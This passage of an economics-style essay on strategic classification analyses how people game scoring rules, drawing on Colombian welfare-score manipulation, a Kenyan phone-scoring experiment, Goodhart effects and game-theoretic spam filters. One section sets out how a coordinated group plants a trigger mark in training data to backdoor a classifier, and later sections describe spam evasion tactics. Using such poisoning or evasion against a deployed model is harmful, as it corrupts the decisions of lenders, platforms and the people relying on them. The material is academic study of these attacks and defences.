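The lender also has to know what rule borrowers think it uses. Suppose it uses a weight of 0.59 but keeps it secret. If borrowers guess 0.9, they game too much and the loss is 0.45, but if they guess 0.3, the loss is only 0.20. Secrecy can therefore help or hurt, and the lender can't tell which without knowing their guesses. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) describes such a Jury as in the dark because of its own secrecy, and finds that it can go wrong by assuming that people respond to the true rule. Hardt and colleagues add that secrets about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often work them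 out from its decisions.

### Borrowers who look ahead

The objection fails when borrowers care about what the lender will do next. Suppose they have to arrange their files months before the lender scores them, and the lender promises to use a weight of 0.59. If they believe the promise, they game their files to suit that weight, and the lender's loss is 0.29.

Now suppose they expect the lender to refit. They won't prepare for 0.59, because they know the lender would then prefer 0.74, and they won't prepare for 0.74, because the lender would then prefer 0.64. The only weight they can correctly expect is 0.68. If they prepare for 0.68 and the lender keeps its promise anyway, its loss is 0.33, slightly more than if it had used 0.68, so the lender gains nothing by keeping a promise that nobody believes.

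The same weight of 0.59 has now led to two different sets of files. A distribution map can't represent this because it assigns exactly one set of data to each model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that the basic map also has no memory, so people always react to a model as if it were the first one used. Researchers have extended the framework to account for history, but history alone doesn't determine the files, since two groups of borrowers with the same history could still expect different things from the lender.

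One could rescue the objection by making the response function depend on borrowers' expectations too. But what sensible borrowers expect depends on what the lender will want to do after seeing their files, which in turn depends on what borrowers expect, so the two problems have to be solved together, as a game. Voters' beliefs also matter, since a forecast has less effect if few people trust it. But voters only have to judge whether the forecaster is right, while these borrowers have to judge whether the lender will be tempted to change its rule.

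Patient borrowers can also try to influence the next rule. Suppose one broker prepares everyone's file. For a year the broker doesn't game, so every file shows x = η, and a lender that refits on those files raises its weight to 1. The next year the broker games in response to that weight, which benefits the clients with the highest γ, and the lender's loss is 1. A lender that assumed borrowers only ever respond to today's rule would see the year of honest files as good news. Experimenting with different weights wouldn't protect the lender either, because the broker could behave differently during the experiment.

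A lender can weaken this incentive by reacting more slowly, since a borrower who must wait years for a more generous rule gains less from acting now to bring it about. Frankel and Kartik describe a related result by Bonatti and Cisternas (2019), in which a series of firms sets prices for customers who stay in the market for a long time. The firms learn more about the customers from a summary of past purchases that gives less weight to recent ones, because customers then have less reason to distort what they buy.

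### Borrowers who act together

A group can influence a model by controlling only some of the files it learns from. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a 2023 theorem, by Hardt and others, about a group that plants a signal in the training data. Its members add a harmless mark to their records and make sure the marked records carry the label they want the model to learn. For example, a group of borrowers might all request amounts ending in 37 cents and make sure to repay. If the lender's model learns that 37 cents predicts repayment, members can use the same mark later to get loans.

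Let α be the share of people in the group, and let ξ (xi) be the share of ordinary records that would carry the mark by chance. If the lender fits the best possible classifier to the data, the chance that a randomly chosen record gets the desired label once someone adds the mark is at least

1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

Suppose the group makes up 1% of borrowers and the mark occurs in one ordinary record in 100,000. Among marked records, the group's outnumber the others by about a thousand to one, so a classifier that fits the data well has to fit the group's records. The formula guarantees the group at least a 99.9% chance of success. If the mark occurs in one ordinary record in 1,000, the guarantee falls to about 90%. For one person among a million borrowers, the formula gives no guarantee.

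The borrower who makes her own file look better takes the lender's rule as given, while the group influences how the lender learns its rule, and may do so before any rule exists. A borrower deciding whether to join the group also has to consider whether enough others will, because a mark that only she uses is worthless. The lender can stop using the cents once it notices the pattern, and the group can then choose another mark. Whether this is worth the group's effort depends on how quickly the lender notices.

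The theorem is less favourable to the group in practice than these figures suggest, because it assumes that members can coordinate and control their labels. Borrowers can control theirs only by repaying. Versions with weaker assumptions give weaker guarantees. But the method doesn't have to be dishonest or harmful to anyone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention research on collective strategies for giving underrepresented artists more exposure on music streaming platforms and for raising prices on ride-hailing platforms. They also show that the group gains at least half of what the platform's promotion is worth if the mark doesn't affect what a product would earn by itself and is at most half as common among ordinary records as the group is in the population.

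### Would better prediction be enough?

A lender can't observe how borrowers respond to a rule it has never used. If the new rule is close to an old one and borrowers' behaviour changes smoothly, the lender can estimate a limit on its likely loss. But it can't use that smoothness to foresee a new trick, such as the first service that sells borrowers a tidied-up credit file. The same lack of data arises in first-order cases. Before navigation apps existed, nobody had data on how drivers would use them, although none of those drivers wanted to fool the app.

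Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that other people's adaptation is not "simply a harder prediction problem". They call an AI system "solipsistic" if its developers build it as if the world would not respond to it. They argue that such a system can undermine itself when it exploits past patterns, because its success gives others a reason to change the behaviour behind those patterns. Formally, a system undermines itself when a change that improves its performance on past data worsens its performance after deployment.

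In the credit model, a lender may fit its score to files it collected before introducing the score. Each increase in the weight from 0.59 towards 1 then improves the fit to those files but raises the lender's loss once borrowers respond.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons more computing power and data won't solve the problem. Widespread deployment creates situations that have never occurred before, people react to the prediction itself, and the number of possible joint reactions grows too fast to calculate. They compare the problem to a repeated game against an adversary who observes the predictor's strategy and responds to it. To predict the adversary, the predictor has to model the adversary's model of the predictor, and so on without end. The predictor has to stop somewhere, and they argue that stopping brings back the assumption that the adversary is fixed.

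The endless regress is the weakest part of the argument. In the credit model, borrowers anticipate the lender and the lender anticipates them, yet one equation gives the answer, because at an equilibrium further rounds of anticipation change nothing. The length of the chain is therefore no obstacle in itself. This doesn't mean the lender could predict real borrowers this way, since there may be several equilibria and the lender would need to know which one, if any, people will reach.

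Trivedi and colleagues' other reasons are stronger, but they apply to both orders of reflexivity. Their examples include cases without any gaming, such as voters who rally to an underdog and drivers whose sense of direction fades because they rely on GPS. Their argument therefore supports the claim that social prediction is hard better than it supports a sharp division between people who use a prediction and people who game the predictor. The disbelieved promise separates the two more cleanly, since it involves no new behaviour and very little calculation.

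Trivedi and colleagues also argue that perfect prediction would not give anyone the right to act on it alone. An applicant may be entitled to reasons for a refusal and a way to challenge it, even if the lender has correctly predicted that she won't repay. This is a reasonable limit on lenders' use of predictions, but it doesn't affect whether gaming poses a harder kind of prediction problem, because the applicant would have the same claim if nobody had ever gamed a credit score.

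## Welfare scores in Colombia and a loan app in Kenya

Borrowers in the credit model know the scoring formula and respond to it as well as they can, but real people may do neither. Welfare records from Colombia show what happened after local officials learned a scoring formula. Participants in an experiment in Kenya earned money according to a score they could raise by changing how they used their phones.

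### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s the Colombian government set up a Census of the Poor, known by its Spanish acronym SISBEN, to decide who should get welfare benefits. Interviewers went door to door and asked about each family's housing, utilities, schooling and income. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality decided when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself.

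Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed records collected from about 18 million people in urban areas between 1994 and 2003. At first, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held unusually many interviews around mayoral elections, especially in 1997. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 points than just below, and the gap grew over the following years.

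Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of roughly 40 million. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to household surveys, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a "back of the envelope" calculation, and it assumes that the surveys show what the scores would have been without cheating.

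To find out who cheated, Camacho and Conover recalculated each score from the recorded answers. Most scores matched, and the number of people with each recalculated score also dropped sharply above 47. So the cheats had generally changed the answers and let the program calculate the score. Camacho and Conover then searched for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They found about 415,000 people in such families. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor. Households could hardly have produced these records by lying to interviewers.

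Officials could use low scores to win votes. Mayors couldn't serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another post. In the six months before an election, the drop above 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been close. The effect was modest. A one standard deviation increase in the closeness of the election was associated with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in the drop. This pattern did not appear in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier. In the published version, Camacho and Conover (2011) describe the timing of the interviews as strategic and the later changes to scores as corrupt.

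They also tested several innocent explanations. The formula doesn't naturally produce a drop at 47. The recession of 1999 is an unlikely cause, because household surveys from 1997 and 2003, which had no effect on anyone's benefits, show no drop. Interviewers also didn't shift towards poorer neighbourhoods in a way that would explain the drop.

But the formula reached officials across the country at about the same time, so there was no comparison group of towns without it. Families were also learning in those years that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which would have made low scores more useful to politicians even without the pamphlet. And the near-identical records account for only about 14% of the estimated three million people. Some of the others may have lied on their own, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid belongings or borrowed children. Families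 who didn't know the formula couldn't aim for exactly 47, so their lies would lower scores without creating a sharp drop. But an interviewer who knew the formula could have created one by helping families, without any orders from a mayor.

The officials' conduct was second-order even though nobody was scoring them. They changed the predictor's data to get votes, and the families got the insurance. In response, the central government began a second census in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and it limited interviews before elections in some municipalities.

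### Paying phone users by their score

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built a similar app and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to use it. Because financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, the app paid people weekly amounts that depended on what it predicted about them, such as their income, intelligence test score or overall phone activity.

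The researchers first recorded how people used their phones when the payment didn't depend on it. Then they offered randomly chosen payments for randomly chosen habits, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed how hard each habit was to change. As in the credit model, they assumed that changing a habit by n actions a week costs a person ½cn², so a payment of β for each action makes her add β/c actions a week.

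In a 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues estimate c, measured in cents, at 0.035 for sending texts, 0.48 for making calls and 1.11 for receiving them. Ten extra texts a week therefore cost a typical person less than 2 cents in money and trouble. Ten extra outgoing calls cost 24 cents, and ten extra incoming calls cost about 56, presumably because she has to persuade other people to call her. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change her habits than someone at the 10th.

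The researchers then compared two scoring rules. The ordinary rule was fitted with LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful features, as if people's habits were fixed. The adjusted rule was chosen to minimise the expected error after people responded to it, like the rule of the lender that commits in advance. Under the ordinary rule for income, people earned 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, lost 0.395 cents for each text sent and gained 0.065 cents for each text received. The adjusted rule kept most of the payment for calls but cut the deduction for each sent text to 0.107 cents, because people can easily send fewer texts. It also paid nothing for incoming texts and deducted 0.121 cents for each evening text.

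In the last stage, the researchers randomly chose which rule each person faced and whether she saw the formula. Everyone in the income group learned that she could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that she was a high earner. People who saw the formula also got an on-screen calculator that showed what different habits would earn. The 2020 version gives these errors, in dollars, for payments that averaged about $3 a week:

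| Condition | Income, ordinary rule | Income, adjusted rule | All three targets, ordinary rule | All three targets, adjusted rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the score affected payments | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Formula secret | 3.24 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Formula disclosed (model's prediction) | 4.66 | 3.83 | 4.34 | 3.85 |
| Formula disclosed (actual) | 3.87 | 3.66 | 4.93 | 4.31 |

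In the 2025 version, Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosing the formula made the ordinary rule perform 23% worse, while the loss with the adjusted rule was 9.3%. The adjustment therefore removed about 59% of the loss from disclosure. This estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 18.7 points and a 95% range of about 22% to 96%. In the 2020 data, each disclosed rule had only 216 to 252 weekly observations across all three targets.

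Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with gaming. Across the three targets, the adjusted rule's error was 13% lower than the ordinary rule's when people saw the formula, but it was also 5% lower when they hadn't seen it and so couldn't have been responding to it. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the adjusted rule may have done better in the second case because its weights were smaller, and smaller weights also protect a rule against random noise.

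Phone habits contained very little information about income that gaming could destroy. In ordinary data, a rule using three habits explained less than 2% of the variation in income, and paying everyone the same amount would have increased the error by only about 1%. Phone activity is a better test of the damage from gaming, because three habits explained about 62% of its variation.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

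*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a measure and a goal can break down when someone uses the measure to pursue the goal.

*Regressional* effects come from random error. Some families with very low poverty scores are very poor, while others score low partly by chance. If true poverty and random error vary equally, a family that scores 20 points below average is, on average, only 10 points poorer than average. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with an inexact measure. Rescaling the scores to match need on average would not change which families a government picks, so it would still include those who scored low by chance.

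*Extremal* effects occur when a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails for extreme ones. In the Kenyan data, people who make more calls tend to earn more. But someone who makes 500 calls a week might be a badly paid telephone salesman. A company that looked for high earners among the heaviest callers would find many people like him, even if none of them had heard of the score.

*Causal* effects come from the organisation's own actions. Colombia's score counts a home's utilities. If the government connected every poor home to the water supply, those families' scores would rise even if their incomes didn't. Piped water would then be a less reliable guide to who was poor.

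*Adversarial* effects are the only kind that requires another agent, someone with different goals who makes the measure fail, often by causing one of the other three effects on purpose. The Colombian officials did this when they changed answers, knowing how the government would use the scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect" when the organisation itself creates the motive by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly invented, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them. The Kenyan app also created a motive this way, though "adversarial" is a strong word for users who have nothing against the app and send ten fewer texts to earn four cents.

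The Kenyan experiment can separate the adversarial effect from the other three because only the adversarial effect depends on whether people have seen the formula. The researchers chose at random who saw it, so any extra error after disclosure must come from people's responses or from chance. Camacho and Conover had no such comparison and had to rule out other causes one at a time.

### When gaming and improvement look the same

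Making a few more phone calls for a week does not make someone a high earner, so people who responded to the income rule were gaming it. The researchers' model assumes that this is true of every target, and that people can change their habits but not the quality the score predicts. This assumption is doubtful for phone activity, because someone who makes more calls to look like an active phone user becomes one, at least for that week.

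Lenders face more difficult cases. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed getting larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. A borrower who saves more may become better able to repay, which is improvement. If she instead borrows from a cousin to raise her balance for a week, that is gaming, but the lender sees the same balance.

Saving counts as improvement only to the extent that it makes people more likely to repay. The lender could test this by paying a random group of applicants to save and checking whether they repay more often than the others. A correlation between saving and repayment isn't enough, because careful people may do both. Björkegren and colleagues credit Kleinberg and others (2019) and Miller and others (2020) with distinguishing strategic behaviour that is useful in itself from behaviour that isn't. Their own experiment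 measures only how much people change their habits, so it can't show whether a score encourages improvement.

Rewarding people for changing the quality behind a score makes sense only if the change is good, and in welfare it may not be. A family that puts off connecting its home to the water supply to stay below 47 points really is worse off. This is not gaming in the strict sense, because the family has changed the living conditions that the score is meant to measure. But the government wants to help poor families, and the cutoff gives them a reason to stay poor.

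### Who bears the cost of a hardened rule

If everyone games equally, as in the credit model, customers spend time and money on gaming without making a company's predictions worse. Björkegren and colleagues allow a policymaker to count this loss to customers when choosing a rule, but a company that cares only about profit has no reason to do so.

Putting less weight on an easily gamed feature also reduces what people spend on gaming it. In the model, a person's net gain from gaming a feature is ½β²/c, where β is the feature's weight and c is how hard it is for her to change it. Halving the weight therefore cuts her gain by three quarters. People with a low c lose the most because they had gained the most from gaming. In the experiment, people who described themselves as good with technology found it somewhat easier to change their habits, so lowering the weight should slightly reduce their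 advantage.

But a hardened rule also gives less credit for honest differences. A high earner who has always sent 100 fewer daytime texts a week than other people would get about 40 cents for this under the ordinary rule and only 11 cents under the hardened one. In a welfare programme, a poor family could lose its benefits because the rule gives less weight to the clearest sign of its poverty, which other families can fake.

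If the rule stays easy to game, other people lose out. The money that Colombia spent on families with falsified scores could have helped people who were really below the threshold. Camacho and Conover acknowledge, however, that if the families whose scores officials lowered were in real need, the cheating may have done some good, and the government would need a better way to identify the poor.

### Should the formula be public?

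Colombia kept its second formula secret, whereas the Kenyan researchers designed a rule that would still work after people had seen it. Their method probably wouldn't have solved Colombia's problem, because it moves weight from features that are easy to change to features that are hard to change. A phone user finds it harder to receive calls than to send texts, but an official typing in answers can change them all equally easily. Checks on officials would be more useful. Camacho and Conover found slightly smaller drops above 47 in places with more newspapers in circulation or more community organisations. These effects were only 0.04 to 0.08 of a standard deviation, and such places may also differ in other ways.

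Secrecy doesn't always protect a lender either. Björkegren and colleagues retell a news story about a swindler who spent several months working out a lender's formula with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest applicants to find mistakes in their scores. The European Union's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

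The Kenyan results suggest that disclosing a well-designed formula reduces its accuracy by about 9%. The loss might be larger if the same formula were used for years and people shared tricks. The researchers tried to allow for this by asking focus groups for the best ways to change each habit and discussing these methods with every participant when she joined. But nobody in the experiment ran a business helping people raise their scores, as someone might if the scores decided who got large loans.

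### How rational are people who are scored?

Jagadeesan and others pointed out in the 2021 work described earlier that people who know the rule and respond to it perfectly should jump suddenly to a cut-off and go no further.

The distribution of Colombian scores did drop sharply at a cut-off, but this isn't good evidence that applicants are rational, because officials who knew the formula probably caused much of the drop. Even the officials did not aim precisely, since 45,000 people had a score of 31, which was 16 points below the threshold of 47. Someone who found each extra point harder to fake would have stopped at the threshold. But an official who copies one set of answers thousands of times does the same work for a score of 31 as for 47, so the usual assumption that faking more points takes more effort doesn't apply to him.

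In Kenya, people who couldn't see the formula often guessed wrongly. When the app rewarded participants for looking like high earners, the rule favored more calls and fewer texts. The 2020 version reports that participants who couldn't see the formula made 6.6 fewer calls a week and sent 14.4 more texts, while those who saw it made 11.8 more calls and sent 15.7 fewer texts. The standard errors ranged from about 9 to 16, so all four changes could be due to chance.

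These weak responses don't show that people were irrational, because the ordinary rule paid only about half a cent for each call. The researchers' cost estimates imply that a typical person would have made about one more call and sent 11 fewer texts a week. The data are consistent with that response and also with none at all. The earlier weeks, when the app paid for one habit at a time, were a better test because the payments were larger and easier to understand. Each extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, far too many to be due to chance.

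Payments in Kenya rose gradually with the score, between a minimum and a maximum, while real lenders often use a cut-off to accept or refuse loans. So the experiment could not test the prediction of sudden jumps. A better test would randomly assign people different cut-offs, tell them the formula, and count how many stopped just above their cut-off.

The researchers' model was more useful for choosing a rule than for predicting its exact error. It correctly predicted that the adjusted rule would do better after disclosure. But it overestimated the ordinary rule's error for income, predicting $4.66 when the actual error was $3.87, and underestimated the error across all three targets.

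Few lenders could afford months of experiments to estimate what it costs people to change their habits, so Björkegren and colleagues also tried cheaper methods. They asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different habits. The costs implied by these predictions were generally too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the experimental estimates. Estimates from a survey of hypothetical questions were too high. The estimated cost of changing the number of texts sent was about 100 times the experimental figure, though the responses still implied that sending texts was easier than making calls.

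Despite these errors, the survey might be good enough to improve a rule. In the 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues use their model to predict that, after disclosure, the ordinary income rule would have an error of $3.88, compared with $3.64 for a rule based on the survey and $3.59 for one based on the full experiment. The survey would therefore provide about four fifths of the full experiment's improvement for income, but none for intelligence. The researchers did not test the survey-based rules on real people.

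Most lenders also see an applicant only once, whereas the app followed people for weeks. To imitate a lender's data, the researchers repeatedly kept one randomly chosen week of payments for each person and estimated the costs again. On average, the costs of changing different habits were almost the same as before, with a correlation above 0.99. But the correlation overstates the agreement, because the estimated costs range from a few hundredths of a cent to more than a billion dollars, and over such a range even a large error in one of the small costs barely affects it. The estimated effect of being good with technology varied so much from one random selection to the next that it was useless. A lender that sees each applicant once may therefore learn which habits are easy to game without learning who games them best, and in the credit model those differences between people are what make the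 score less accurate.

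## Spam filters and image classifiers under attack

An email provider faces senders who profit when its spam filter fails and who return every day with new messages, whereas most loan applicants have nothing against the lender. The provider's records of past spam can be a poor guide to what these senders will do next.

### A filter that can watch for one trick

Suppose a spammer can send two styles of message. A fake invoice earns him 10 if it reaches an inbox, and a pill advertisement earns him 4. The provider's filter can watch for only one style each day, and it catches every message in that style. Whatever the spammer gains, the provider and its customers lose, so the game is zero-sum.

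No fixed choice is stable. If the provider always watches for invoices, the spammer sends advertisements and earns 4. If it always watches for advertisements, he sends invoices and earns 10. If he always sends the same style, the provider watches for that style and he earns nothing. As in matching coins, both sides have to choose at random.

Let w be the probability that the provider watches for invoices. The spammer then earns 10(1 − w) on average from an invoice and 4w from an advertisement. These are equal when w = 5/7, and he then earns 20/7 (about 2.86) whichever style he sends. Now let s be the probability that he sends an invoice. The provider expects to lose 4(1 − s) if it watches for invoices and 10s if it watches for advertisements. These are equal when s = 2/7. In equilibrium, the provider therefore watches for invoices, the more lucrative style, on five days in seven, although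 the spammer sends them on only two days in seven.

The provider could publish the figure of 5/7 without doing worse, as long as it hid each day's choice. A forecaster facing a hostile opponent likewise has to hide the figure she has drawn. If the provider had to reveal each day's choice, it would do best to watch for invoices every day and lose 4.

The probability of 5/7 comes from what the spammer stands to gain, and past spam alone would not lead the provider to it. The provider's records would show that five in seven spam messages were advertisements. If it wanted to catch as many messages as possible, it would watch for advertisements every day, and the spammer would switch to invoices and earn 10. If it weighted each message by the harm done, watching for either style would save exactly 20/7, so it would have no reason to prefer one rule to another.

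The records can even be misleading, because a style of spam can become rarer as it becomes more dangerous. If invoices became twice as profitable, earning 20, the provider should watch for them with probability 5/6, but the spammer would send them only one time in six.

A provider that keeps retraining on the latest spam does even worse. After a day of invoices, it watches for invoices, so the spammer sends advertisements and earns 4. It then watches for advertisements, so he sends invoices and earns 10. He earns 7 a day on average, more than twice what he would earn against the random rule.

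### A filter that expects disguises

Spammers attacked early filters in a similar way. They learned to add innocent words to their messages and to break up suspicious words with punctuation, and when providers adjusted their filters, the spammers found new tricks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) were among the first to treat this contest as a game. They argued that methods for tracking gradual change in data would not be enough, because those methods account for change over time but not for change in response to the classifier.

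Dalvi and colleagues started with naive Bayes, which was then the standard method for filtering spam. It gives each word a number based on how much more often the word appears in spam than in other mail, adds up the numbers and blocks a message if the total is too high. Suppose a message scores 3 and the filter blocks anything above 0. If "linguistics" has a value of −2 and "seminar" has a value of −1.5, the spammer can add both words to bring the score down to −0.5. The spammer in their model looks for the set of changes that costs him least and gets the message through, and makes those changes only if they cost less than he gains.

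Their improved filter works backwards from each message that arrives. It finds the original messages that a spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities. A message that scores −0.5 but would score 1.5 without the word "linguistics" is suspicious, because it is just what a spammer would write to get past the old filter with the least effort.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 for each word added or replaced. The table gives the number of spam messages missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than letting a spam message through.

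| What the spammer could do | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the improved filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message once the spammer could add 20 words. The improved filter missed about as many as the ordinary filter had missed when the spam was undisguised. It blocked no legitimate messages except one in the test with synonyms, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

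These results are so good partly because the provider designs the improved filter knowing exactly how the spammer makes decisions. Each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer assumes that the provider is still using the old filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied attackers who have to work out what the classifier does.

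Dalvi and colleagues explain that the improved filter blocks fewer legitimate messages because a spammer is unlikely to send his spam undisguised. But their formula then treats a message as having no chance of being spam if the old filter would have blocked it and a spammer could easily have disguised it. The improved filter is designed for spammers who adapt only to the old one, so a spammer who understood this could get his original message through.

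Dalvi and colleagues also had the filter and a spammer play repeatedly, with the spammer only able to add words. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once the spammer had used innocent words heavily, the filter treated them as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to them.

In general, the cycle can't be avoided by solving the whole game for its Nash equilibrium, because there are far too many possible filters to search. Ten words, each present or absent, make 1,024 possible messages, and since a filter can block or accept each message, there are 2 to the power 1,024 possible filters, a number with 309 digits. Dalvi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and can be found fairly quickly if every change to a message either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. Using an equilibrium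 also means assuming that the opponent plays perfectly, which Dalvi and colleagues considered highly unrealistic for spammers.

### Does the spammer see the filter first?

Later researchers made the problem manageable by restricting the filter to a weighted sum of features and letting the sender alter messages, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. They then had to decide whether the filter's designer or the sender moves first.

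Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied the case where the provider and the senders choose at the same time. They argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is rational only if neither side sees the other's move, both know each other's objectives and options, both act rationally, and there is only one equilibrium. The last condition matters because if each side follows a different equilibrium, both may do arbitrarily badly.

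Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, instead made the provider the leader. This suits a spammer who can probe the filter before launching a campaign, for instance by sending test messages to his own account. The model is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes he has full knowledge of the filter, whereas providers don't publish complete descriptions of their security measures. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out another demanding assumption, that the provider knows the attacker's costs and options perfectly.

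In the spam game with invoices and advertisements, the order of moves made no difference as long as the provider could choose at random and keep the day's choice secret. That is a special feature of zero-sum games, and real spam is not quite zero-sum. If a filter blocks a wedding invitation, the recipient loses but no spammer gains. A spammer also won't alter his message so much that it stops selling anything, even if this would confuse the filter. Brückner and Scheffer therefore consider a worst-case filter too pessimistic, since it guards against senders who would do harm for its own sake. Hardt and colleagues similarly rejected zero-sum models for college admissions because both sides benefit when a good student gets in.

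The simplest version of the Stackelberg model closely resembles the credit model. Suppose the sender wants each message to have as low a spam score as possible, and changing a message costs him ρ/2 times the squared distance he moves it. If the filter has weights w, his best move is to shift every message against the weights by w/ρ, which lowers its score by

‖w‖²/ρ,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Doubling all the weights therefore quadruples the effect of gaming on the score, as it did for borrowers. Since every message moves by the same amount, the provider can correct for it by requiring spam to clear a higher score in training and letting legitimate mail come closer to the threshold.

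In a more realistic version, the sender cares little about messages that would get through anyway and concentrates on the ones the filter would block. Brückner and Scheffer's model reproduced this difference between spam and legitimate mail even though it treated all senders, honest and dishonest, as one player with one set of penalties. When the penalty for changing a message was low, the sender added or deleted about 32 words in an average spam message but only 3 in a legitimate one. When the penalty was 16 times as high, he altered about 16 words in a spam message and almost none in a legitimate one.

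### How the game-theoretic filters did on real mail

Brückner and Scheffer compared these filters on four collections of email, the largest with about 170,000 messages from a commercial provider. They trained each filter on small samples from the oldest 4,000 messages, then tested it on later mail in chronological order. This is a fairer test than one with an invented spammer, because the later messages came from people trying to get past the filters of the time.

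The table counts significant differences over 80 comparisons, 20 successive periods in each of the four collections. The remaining comparisons showed no significant difference.

| Filter | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against the Nash filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stackelberg, worst-case sender | 29 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 57 losses |
| Stackelberg, sender wants low scores | 48 wins, 6 losses | 17 wins, 33 losses |
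| Stackelberg, sender concentrates on blocked mail | 57 wins, 5 losses | 16 wins, 14 losses |
| Nash | 72 wins, 0 losses | – |

Logistic regression, a standard method, ignores the possibility of an opponent. Every filter that modeled an opponent outperformed it, but the filter that assumed a worst-case sender performed much worse than those that modeled the sender as having his own goals. The best Stackelberg filter and the Nash filter performed almost equally well, so the comparison doesn't settle whether spammers move second.

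The game-theoretic filters had only a small advantage where the sender had little time to adapt. In one collection covering only about three months, most filters did about equally well. The advantage also shrank as the amount of training mail grew, and the game-theoretic filters took much longer to train. Hardt and colleagues also note that Brückner and Scheffer define the equilibrium for the messages in the training sample, whereas a provider cares about all the mail that will arrive later.

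A filter designed for an opponent may do worse when it doesn't face one. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer measured this with a simulated sender who either left his messages alone or altered them according to the equilibrium strategy. They used the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks, and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

| Collection and filter | Sender changes nothing | Sender plays the equilibrium |
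| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial provider, ordinary | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Commercial provider, Nash | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists, ordinary | 0.987 | 0.958 |
| Mailing lists, Nash | 0.984 | 0.976 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter scored 0.033 lower than the ordinary filter when the sender was passive and only 0.013 higher when he was active. Its average score would therefore be higher only if the sender were active more than about 72% of the time, compared with about 14% on the mailing lists. The test may understate the Nash filter's benefit, because the sender prepared his messages for that filter. Messages tailored to the ordinary filter could have lowered the ordinary filter's score further.

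The same experiments also show that little can be learned about an opponent from past mail. The Nash filter needs a figure for how costly it is for senders to change their messages. Brückner and colleagues tried to find the best figure by training on the oldest 2,000 messages and testing on the next 2,000. The choice of figure made almost no difference in those tests but mattered much more for later mail. They concluded that the sender's costs are difficult to estimate without mail from the period in question or other knowledge of the sender. The provider in the small game had the same problem, since its records didn't contain the spammer's profits.

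In 2010 Christian Kanzow found a flaw in Brückner and Scheffer's earlier proof that the Nash filter's equilibrium is unique, and the three then proved uniqueness under new conditions. Roughly, the penalties on the sender for changing messages and on the provider for using large weights must be high enough. When they violated this requirement by a factor of up to four, repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium, but with larger violations some runs reached different equilibria or did not converge.

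### Small changes to an image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes images that a classifier labels correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, even though both versions look the same to people.

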